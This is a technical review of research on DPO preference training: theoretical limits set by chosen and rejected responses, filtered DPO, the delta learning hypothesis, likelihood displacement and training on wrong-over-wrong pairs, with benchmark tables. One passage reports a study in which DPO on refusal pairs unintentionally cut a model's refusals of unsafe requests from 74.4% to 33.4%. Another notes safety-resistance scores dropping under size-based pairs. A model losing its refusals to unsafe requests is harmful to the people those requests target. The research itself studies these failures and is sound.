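Theorem 4.3 describes the policy that DPO would reach if training ran all the way to the minimum of the loss. Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ for the distribution of rejected ones. The optimum is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

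The formula assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, that the data are unlimited and that the policy can represent any distribution. It doesn't require preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

There is a short way to derive it. Take two responses $a$ and $b$, and write $\rho$ for the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$. Among the pairs that contain both, independence implies that $a$ is the chosen one with probability

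$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)+\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \sigma\big(\log\rho(a)-\log\rho(b)\big).$$

The DPO loss fits the difference between the two implicit rewards to this probability. The fit is perfect when $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $\log\rho$ plus a constant, and solving for $\pi_\theta$ gives the theorem.

In many real datasets, the quality of the chosen response is not independent of the quality of the rejected one. If a builder pairs the best and worst responses from the same batch, a strong batch raises the quality of both. Most responses also appear only once in a dataset, so a ratio computed from raw counts would be infinite or zero. The formula describes the smooth distributions that the responses are drawn from, and it applies to a real model only as far as the model generalises from single examples to those distributions.

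A small example shows how much depends on β. Three possible responses, A, B and C, have these probabilities:

- chosen: $\pi_w = (0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$
- rejected and reference: $\pi_l = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = (0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.5)$

The ratios $\pi_w/\pi_l$ are 3, 1 and 0.2. At β = 1, multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is exactly the chosen distribution. Pan and colleagues use this case to illustrate the ceiling, and add that nobody should expect a model to write responses much better than its chosen samples. At β = 0.5, the formula squares the ratios to 9, 1 and 0.04. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 1.8, 0.3 and 0.02, which rescale to about 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01, so the policy produces A more often than the chosen data do. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratios to the tenth power, and A gets more than 99.99% of the probability.

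If A, B and C deserve marks of 8, 5 and 2 out of ten, the chosen responses average 6.5 and the reference policy averages 4.1. The table shows the policy's average mark with these rejected responses and with a better set, in which A, B and C have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| β | Original rejected responses (average 4.1) | Better rejected responses (average 5.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
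| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range for β and use 0.1 in their own runs. At such values the formula puts nearly all the probability on the response with the highest ratio of chosen to rejected appearances. In this example that is the best response in the data, so the policy ends up much better than the average chosen response. A small β therefore undermines the claim that the quality of the chosen responses sets the limit. It also supports the other half of their view, since at β = 0.1 the quality of the rejected responses hardly matters as long as A keeps the highest ratio. Changing the marks to 3, 2 and 1 wouldn't change the probabilities, and the policy would then converge on a response marked 3.

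Even at β = 1, the ceiling depends on the rejected responses coming from the reference policy. Suppose the chosen responses come from the reference policy instead and average 4.1, while the rejected ones follow the distribution (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and average 3.2. The formula then gives a policy that averages 5.1, which is higher than either set. *Differential Information Distribution* relies on this possibility of outperforming the chosen responses when it reaches its target with chosen responses from the reference policy, and supporters of delta learning also rely on it.

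This doesn't mean that real DPO runs go far beyond their chosen data. A policy at the formula's optimum for β = 0.1 would give almost the same answer every time, but Pan and colleagues trained for two epochs at a low learning rate. How close a real run comes to that optimum has to be measured.

### When the rejected responses keep up with the policy

Theorem 4.5 covers a case in which the ceiling is much firmer. The chosen responses stay fixed, perhaps because people or a stronger model wrote them, and each training step uses fresh rejected responses from the current policy. The gradient of the DPO loss is then approximately

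$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right).$$

This is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a smaller KL term that adds a mild pull towards the reference policy. The effects of the rejected responses cancel out. When the two implicit rewards are close together, every pair has a weight of about one half, so DPO pushes down equally hard on every rejected response. These responses are the policy's own samples, and the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over a policy's own samples is exactly zero because its probabilities sum to one.

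The derivation again assumes independent draws, and it approximates σ near zero with a straight line. If the rejected response's implicit reward exceeds the chosen one's by 1, the line gives a weight of 0.75 and the true weight is 0.73. At a difference of 4, the line gives 1.5 and the true weight is 0.98. The result is therefore most reliable early in training or when β is very small.

Putting the current policy in place of $\pi_l$ in the formula from Theorem 4.3 shows where this kind of training stops:

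$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_w(y\mid x)^{1/(1+\beta)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

With the numbers from the example and β = 0.1, the policy settles at about (0.57, 0.31, 0.12) and averages 6.3, just below the chosen responses' average of 6.5. With fixed rejected responses, it averaged 8.0. Here its rejected responses improve as the policy does, which removes the contrast that could have raised its average above that of the chosen responses.

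### Five tiers of quality

Pan and colleagues ran their experiments on Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a dataset of conversations. For each prompt, they collected five responses from several sources and used scores from a Skywork reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then fixed the tier of one response in each preference pair and varied the tier of the other.

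The table gives the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs. The second and third columns show the mean reward-model scores of the chosen and rejected responses. AlpacaEval is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. MMLU tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods, IFEval tests whether it follows instructions that code can check, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

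| Chosen / rejected | Chosen score | Rejected score | AlpacaEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 46.8 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 61.3 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
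| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 | 76.0 | 79.0 |
| Best only, supervised fine-tuning | −0.93 | – | 35.8 | 61.6 | 57.1 | 74.1 | 79.5 |

On AlpacaEval, improving the chosen response from low to best raises the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Varying the rejected response moves it only between 33.6% and 36.5%, even though the rejected responses' rewards span 5.3 points and the chosen responses' span 4.0. Per point of reward, the chosen response affects the win rate about five times as much.

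The other benchmarks support this view less clearly. On IFEval and GSM8K, lowering the rejected response from high to worst quality helps slightly more than raising the chosen one from low to best. Pan and colleagues describe a "universally climbing pattern" as the chosen responses improve, but the medium tier does worse than the low tier on both benchmarks. They also report no steady trend for the rejected responses, but the AlpacaEval win rate rises a little at every step as the rejected response gets worse.

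Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone reaches 35.8% on AlpacaEval, almost as much as DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones. This is strong evidence that the chosen response sets the limit on that benchmark. But the same DPO run scores three to five points higher on MMLU, TruthfulQA and IFEval, so the rejected responses seem to help there. The comparison isn't exact, since supervised fine-tuning used twice the peak learning rate of DPO.

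Pan and colleagues also tested Theorem 4.5 directly by running DPO with the best responses fixed as chosen and the policy's own samples as rejected. As the theorem predicts, this performed about as well as supervised fine-tuning. It scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning, and the two methods were within a point of each other on every other benchmark. On Open Assistant 2, the AlpacaEval scores were 19.0% and 18.7%.

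Open Assistant 2 also produced the most awkward result, a drop in IFEval scores. AlpacaEval scores behaved as expected, rising from 15.2% to 20.9% as the chosen response improved and staying between 19.2% and 20.9% as the rejected one varied. But the model scored 74.3 on IFEval before training, and every DPO run lowered that score, to between 66.5 and 72.7. Better chosen responses made the drop smaller but did not prevent it. Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses alone gave 71.5, which suggests that those responses were the problem. The reward model had scored each of them highest out of five, but they may still have been worse at following checkable instructions than what the original model could already write.

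### Quality against gap

When the chosen response improves and the rejected one stays the same, the gap between them also grows. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap. The table shows the comparisons that best separate them.

| What changes | Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
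| Both responses improve, large gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 (+8.7) |
| Both responses improve, small gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 (+7.1) |
| Only the rejected response gets worse | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 (+1.4) |
| Only the rejected response gets worse | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 (+0.8) |

Improving both responses with a nearly constant gap between them adds 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses adds only 0.8 to 1.4. The paper also reports a larger gain from widening the gap, 3.0 to 4.6 points, and describes chosen quality as constant in those comparisons. But the chosen scores differ by 0.6 and 1.4 points, so some of the gain must come from better chosen responses. Every dataset has an average gap of at least 1.3, which leaves nearly equal pairs untested. Pan and colleagues accept that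 DPO has little to learn from such pairs.

The source of the responses had a larger effect than the gap. Replacing a tenth of the pairs with pairs that included the starting model's own responses raised AlpacaEval from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from about 26% to 27.7% when they were poor. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplify good chosen responses but can't make up for bad ones. They describe the added responses as rejected ones, but in their algorithm the best of eight samples becomes the chosen response whenever it outscores the original. Better chosen responses may therefore explain part of the gain.

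The same reward model defined quality in all these results, so they depend on how well it scores responses. Pan and colleagues defend it with a comparison on 10,000 prompts where its ranking differed from that of a language-model judge. DPO did better when trained on the data that the reward model had selected.

### Discarding pairs with a poor chosen response

If poor chosen responses hold DPO back, one remedy is to remove them. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues had tried this the year before in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They reason that labelling a good response as rejected does limited harm, because the model can write many other good responses. Labelling a poor response as chosen does more harm, because training raises its probability at the expense of all other responses.

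Morimura and colleagues support this with a calculation. If the gradients of the two log-probabilities have the same length and are at right angles, a DPO step changes both log-probabilities by the same amount in opposite directions. The probability itself then changes more for the more likely response, which during training is generally the chosen one. If the chosen response is four times as likely as the rejected one, its probability moves about four times as far. They found that both assumptions roughly held for 120 pairs of responses to a single prompt, using GPT-2 large, but they still call the assumptions strong.

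In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue almost the opposite, that rejected responses influence the DPO loss most and keep the chosen ones from becoming more likely. Both claims can be true. The loss depends on log-probabilities, so a tiny drop in the probability of a rare rejected response can reduce it as much as a large rise in the probability of a common chosen one. Rejected responses can therefore do more to reduce the loss even if their quality has little effect on how good the final policy is.

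Filtered DPO starts with a supervised fine-tuned model and a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that DPO will use. Each epoch has four steps.

1. The current policy writes one new response to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores that response and the chosen response in the pair.
3. If the new response scores higher, the pair leaves the dataset for good.
4. The policy trains on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO.

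The filter does not use the rejected response, and the new responses never become training data. The standard rises as the policy improves, so a pair that passes the filter in the first epoch can fail it in a later one.

Morimura and colleagues tested this on instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and grade the results. For their low-quality dataset, the model wrote two responses to each prompt, and the better one became the chosen response. For the high-quality dataset, it wrote 16. The best became the chosen response, and a random one of the rest became the rejected response. A third dataset mixed the two in equal parts. With perfect scoring and identical sampling, a new response from the untrained model would beat the better of two earlier ones a third of the time and the best of 16 one time in 17. So even before training, the filter should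 remove a much larger share of the low-quality pairs.

With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO on the mixed data did about as well as ordinary DPO on the high-quality data. With a 160-million-parameter model, ordinary DPO did worse on the mixed data than on the high-quality data, while reinforcement learning with a reward model did about equally well on both. Filtering also improved results by 4.1% (standard error 1.9%) when all the data were of low quality.

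The high-quality and low-quality datasets differ in both the quality of the chosen responses and the gap between chosen and rejected responses, so they don't isolate the effect of chosen-response quality. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average chosen response scored 2.1 points above the model's own average in the high-quality data and 0.6 above it in the low-quality data. The gap between chosen and rejected responses was 2.2 points in the high-quality data and 1.2 in the low-quality data. The later experiments by Pan and colleagues are more informative because they vary the two separately.

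Morimura and colleagues also tried a more realistic mixture on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a quarter of the responses from the original dataset and the rest from the 2.8-billion-parameter model they were training. When GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, filtering raised the win rate from 54% to 63% on helpfulness and from 89% to 94% on harmlessness. Two people compared the models trained with and without filtering on 50 prompts from each set, and preferred the one trained with filtering 66% and 60% of the time. Filtering took no extra time, since the shrinking dataset made up for the time spent generating responses.

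All the models were small even for 2024, and the paper calls for tests on larger ones. The filter also repeats the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model overrates a poor chosen response, that response tends to pass the filter every round. Such responses therefore make up a growing share of what is left, and the filter caught a smaller fraction of the bad pairs as training went on.

A chosen response only has to outscore the policy's own answer to stay in the data, so a weak policy sets a low standard. In one example from the paper, a user asks the 2.8-billion-parameter model how to take care of a wooden table. Before preference training, the model recommends keeping the table well hydrated, with plenty of water at all times.

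## The view that the difference between the two responses is enough

Filtering out pairs with a poor chosen response makes sense only if such pairs do more harm than good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that these pairs can be useful as they are, because a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses (the "delta") even if it can already write something better than either.

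They write μ(x, y) for the utility of response y to prompt x. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with a chosen response of higher utility than the rejected one, for which two conditions hold:

1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen response is no better than what the model can already produce, so supervised fine-tuning on it hurts the model or at best doesn't help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair improves the model beyond the utility of the chosen response.

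The claim is only that such pairs exist, and Geng and colleagues report that some pairs with a positive gap make the model worse. "Low" is relative to the model in training. A strong model's chosen responses can meet the first condition and still be good answers, so in many of the pairs in these experiments, the two responses aren't both poor.

### Training on the output of weaker models

In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated above 1,100 on Arena. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (rated 1,103) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (1,176) on the remaining data, called UltraFeedback-Weak. Both were rated higher than the best model left in the data, Vicuna-33B (1,091). The table gives averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, truthfulness and instruction following.

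| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The damage from supervised fine-tuning is much larger than the gain from DPO. On IFEval, the 8B model's score fell from 78.2 to 59.9 with supervised fine-tuning and rose from 78.2 to 81.1 with DPO on the same data.

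An Arena rating describes a model's answers overall, so some of the chosen responses were probably better than what Llama would have written. A later experiment mostly rules this out by using Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels swapped lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4 gain is small, but the results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts.

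### Bold section headers

In one experiment, Geng and colleagues measured a response's utility only by its number of bold section headers. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write responses with an exact number of headers, checked the counts with code, and trained the same model on 16,384 examples.

| Training | Headers in chosen response | Headers in rejected response | Average headers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
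| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training a model to prefer responses with three headers over responses with two raised the average number of headers it wrote from 5.9 to 81.1, although no training response had more than three. The model uses the same parameters for every response, so an update that favours three headers over two also favours ten over five. Theorem 4.1 of Pan and colleagues leaves out this effect.

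This is a success by the experiment's definition of utility, but the responses are unreadable. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, nearly every word is a bold header. The pairs fit both "more headers are better" and "three headers are ideal", because they include no response with four or more. The difference between the responses therefore pushes the model toward more headers without setting a limit, and how far the model goes depends on settings such as the learning rate and β. The lack of a limit is harmless if the responses differ only in quality, since more quality is always welcome, but it is a problem if they differ in length, formatting or confidence of tone, which people like only up to a point.

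DPO isn't responsible for all of the overshoot. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with exactly nine headers produced an average of 24.6 headers, so this model seems prone to producing far too many headers once training encourages them.

### Matching a dataset built with stronger models

Geng and colleagues ran a realistic test on the preference data for Tülu 3. Its builders had collected responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, but Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen responses, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones, and no judge scored either. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation. They also built versions with other small models, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the starting model Pan and colleagues used.

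The averages below cover eleven benchmarks. MATH tests competition mathematics.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 41.6 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 57.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 31.2 |
| + Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 39.9 |
| + Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 40.9 |
| + Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 42.6 |
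| + Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 42.6 |

The lead of 63.4 over 63.0 is too small to mean much, especially because Geng and colleagues picked the best of five random seeds, following Tülu 3's developers. But matching that dataset is impressive. The recipe also worked on another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, scoring 55.0 against 54.8 for that model's own preference data.

The IFEval results are the clearest evidence that Tülu improved beyond the level of the chosen responses. Qwen 3B scores 64.0 and Tülu 71.3, yet training on Qwen 3B's responses raised Tülu's score to 78.6. The gain on MATH is less convincing because Qwen 3B scores twice as high as Tülu there, so Tülu may simply have learned from a model that is better at math. This difference doesn't show in the averages, which are similar at 57.5 and 57.2.

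GPT-4o gave the chosen responses an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data. The experiment therefore shows that decent chosen responses can replace very good ones, which is a weaker result than showing that a model can learn from poor ones.

### Model size as a label of quality

These pairs rely on the larger model in a family writing the better response. Geng and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs, and its labels matched the size-based ones 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 with the size-based labels. Apparently DPO can still work with a fair number of pairs in the wrong order, at least when the chosen responses are better on average.

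They compare the 80.5% with an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. The 65% comes from different responses, so the comparison doesn't show that size is a better label than GPT-4's judgement.

A model's size is a poor guide to how safe its responses are. Qwen 3B scores an average of 57.6 for resisting attempts to manipulate it into unsafe answers, compared with 71.1 for the smaller Qwen 1.5B. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 3B's responses over Qwen 1.5B's lowered its score from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 preference data also lowered it, to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the drops come from the prompts the two datasets share. But they also suggest that the chosen Qwen responses are worse than the rejected ones on this trait.

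### The theorem and its condition

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input $x$ is a random vector with $d$ coordinates, and a fixed vector $\theta^*$ determines its correct label. A model is also a vector, and its accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of its angle with $\theta^*$. Two teacher models with cosines $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$ label every input, and a student model with cosine $\alpha_0$ trains to prefer the better teacher's labels.

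The training step for one pair is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)x$, where $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the teachers' labels, 0 or 1. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The part of $v$ that points towards the truth has size $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however bad the teachers are. The rest of $v$ consists of their errors. The student improves at first if

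$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e,$$

where $e$ is the overlap between the student's own errors and the errors in $v$. Formally, it is the dot product of the parts of the two vectors at right angles to $\theta^*$, with the student scaled to length one.

Teachers with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 are about 60% and 53% accurate, and a student with a cosine of 0.8 is about 80% accurate. For this student and these teachers, the useful signal on the left is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves if the overlap is below 0.072 / 0.8 = 0.09.

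A small overlap is likely in high dimensions because two random directions are almost at right angles there. If the errors in this example point in random directions, the overlap averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $0.83/\sqrt{d-1}$. The chance that it is below 0.09 is roughly 86% with 100 dimensions and more than 99.9% with 1,000.

The guaranteed improvement can be tiny, though. If the errors in this example are at right angles, the best stopping point raises the student's accuracy from 79.5% to 79.6%. Moving about twice as far removes the gain. A student that kept moving indefinitely would end up with 54.6% accuracy, worse than the better teacher. Geng and colleagues call the best stopping point a "sweet spot" in the length of training.

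Several features of the theorem don't carry over to language models. With only two classes, two wrong labels are identical, so $y_c - y_r$ is zero and the pair has no effect. Every pair that changes the student therefore contains one right label and one wrong one, and the right one is chosen about 57% of the time in this example. The theorem covers pairs from two weak teachers, but not pairs in which both answers are wrong. With two classes, making one label less likely also makes the other more likely, whereas a language model can move probability from both responses to a third.

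Language models' errors aren't random either, because models trained on similar text make similar mistakes. This helps when both teachers make the same mistake, because the mistake cancels out of $v$. It does harm when the better teacher and the student make a mistake that the weaker teacher doesn't, because training then reinforces it.

### Where the gains level off

To find out how large a gap has to be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of the seven Qwen 2.5 models between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Benchmark averages rose as the gap between the two models' scores grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same pattern.

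This may explain part of the disagreement with Pan and colleagues, who found that widening the gap did little. Their smallest average gap may already have been on the plateau, but they used a different scoring scale, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

The quality of the chosen response matters up to a point. Qwen 1.5B averages 11.4 points below Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and using it for the chosen responses gave a smaller gain than the gap between chosen and rejected responses alone would predict. Chosen responses from models stronger than Tülu added little over those from a model about as strong as Tülu. Supervised fine-tuning helped only when the responses came from models stronger than Tülu, and it helped more the stronger those models were. But DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat supervised fine-tuning on responses from the 72B model. Tülu had already been through supervised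 fine-tuning on strong responses, which may have left little to gain from more of it.

Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. If the chosen response sets the limit, these datasets should have been among the best. Geng and colleagues saw that both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely during training. They suspect that this is especially harmful when both are much better than the model can write, because DPO then makes good behaviour less likely.

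### Why both responses can become less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of the chosen responses "likelihood displacement". They found it even when training on a single prompt with responses of one token each (a token is a word or part of a word). When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

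Their explanation starts from the last layer of the model, which holds a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. The model scores a token by multiplying this vector with its current internal state. In their simplified model, training on a chosen token $y_c$ and a rejected token $y_r$ changes the log-probability of any other token $z$ in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y_c} - W_{y_r}),$$

plus a term that is the same for every token. If the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common.

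A made-up example with two coordinates, agreement and emphasis, shows how this can favour the opposite answer. Let "Yes" be (1, 0), "No" be (−1, 0) and "Never" be (−1.5, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −1). Adding this difference to the internal state lowers the score of "Never" by 1.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, but raises the score of "Yes" by 0.5. The change therefore raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but also raises "Yes" relative to both.

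For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score based on the model's internal states. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these states over the chosen response and $H_r$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2.$$

In one experiment, models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, though in the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. The edit distance between the chosen and rejected responses didn't predict the fall.

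Razin and colleagues call a fall in the chosen response's probability benign if the probability shifts to equally good responses and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, although nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which measure how similar the model's embeddings of the two responses are, prevented the drop.

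This explanation fits the two failed Qwen datasets, since models from one family may write similar responses, and the responses that replace them would come from the weaker Tülu. But Geng and colleagues didn't measure how similar the responses were or which responses became more probable. Pairing the 32B model with the 14B model also didn't do the same damage, even though their responses are presumably about as similar. The explanation is therefore plausible but untested. If it is right, displacement could do less harm with weak pairs, because a model that moves away from two poor responses may well write something better.

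### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

Geng and colleagues built partly on *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024), in which Yao, Ding and colleagues trained a model only on pairs of wrong answers. They chose tasks in which an answer can be more or less wrong. For instance, if the shortest path through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than 11. They sampled ten answers per question, used the answer key to discard the correct ones, and asked language models which of the remaining answers were less wrong.

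The best method had GPT-4o score the answers and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest differences. It ordered pairs correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o was worse at ranking its own wrong answers than those of the other models.

Yao and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on 4,000 pairs per experiment. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on Llama's own responses. The wrong-over-wrong pairs are those with the largest score differences.

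| Task | Before training | Wrong over wrong | Right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling three blanks from facts | 55.5 | 58.4 | 80.5 |
| Commonsense questions | 66.9 | 68.1 | 69.2 |
| Shortest path | 14.2 | 29.2 | 15.3 |

The model learned to give more correct answers from preference data that contained none. On shortest-path problems, it did better than when trained on pairs in which a correct answer was preferred to a wrong one, and the same was true when the answers came from three different models (30.3% against 26.8%). When the model could already answer many factual questions, training on correct answers helped far more. Each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

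More accurate labels didn't reliably help. When Yao and colleagues used the answer key to rank the wrong answers, shortest-path accuracy rose only to 18.2%. The key-based pairs included small differences as well as large ones, so the size of the gap may have mattered more than getting every label right. Geng and colleagues found something similar when they replaced size-based labels with GPT-4o's.

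The tasks are well suited to this kind of training. Going from 11 to 8 is a step towards 5, and the model can't overshoot as it did with bold headers, because no path can be shorter than the shortest one. Many wrong answers can't be ranked this way. A made-up legal citation that sounds more plausible is no closer to a real one, and a judge that preferred it would train the model to deceive.

### Larger-over-smaller pairs in open models

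The Allen Institute for AI adopted the idea for *Olmo 3* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made its reasoning model worse, because the model had already learned most of what it could by imitation. Pairing the same responses with much worse ones gave a useful training signal. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) names Qwen3-0.6B as the source of the worse responses. Because the chosen responses came from a strong model, the result is evidence that a model can learn from contrast after imitation stops working, but not that it can learn from weak data.

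Its developers combined size-based pairs with judged ones in the final recipe, according to *from research to practice*, a set of slides on the website of Lambert's RLHF Book. For the judged pairs, they made sure the pool included weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one.

According to the same slides, Hugging Face arrived at a similar setup for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model it released in 2025. BestHub's *Smol Training Playbook*, a third-party summary of Hugging Face's training guide, lists Qwen3-32B as the source of the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B as the source of the rejected ones. It also mentions a reward model that scores several candidates per prompt, so model size may not have been the only basis for the labels there either.

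The results also depend on the model being trained. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after supervised fine-tuning, which didn't happen with an ordinary model. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the model's parts, DPO improved the quality of its responses while preserving its reasoning.

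### When the two models differ in more than quality

The most serious challenge comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If the same model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes them predicts the label. Suppose that a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed when it didn't help, would pick the chosen response with probability

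$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose one model writes the chosen responses and uses bullet points in 70% of them, while another writes the rejected responses and uses them in 40%. Picking the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, would identify the chosen response 65% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this, so a model trained with DPO can learn to use bullet points instead of learning whatever makes the chosen answers better.

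Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an existing preference dataset, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and made new datasets, each with responses from one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while training on the single-pair datasets lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data.

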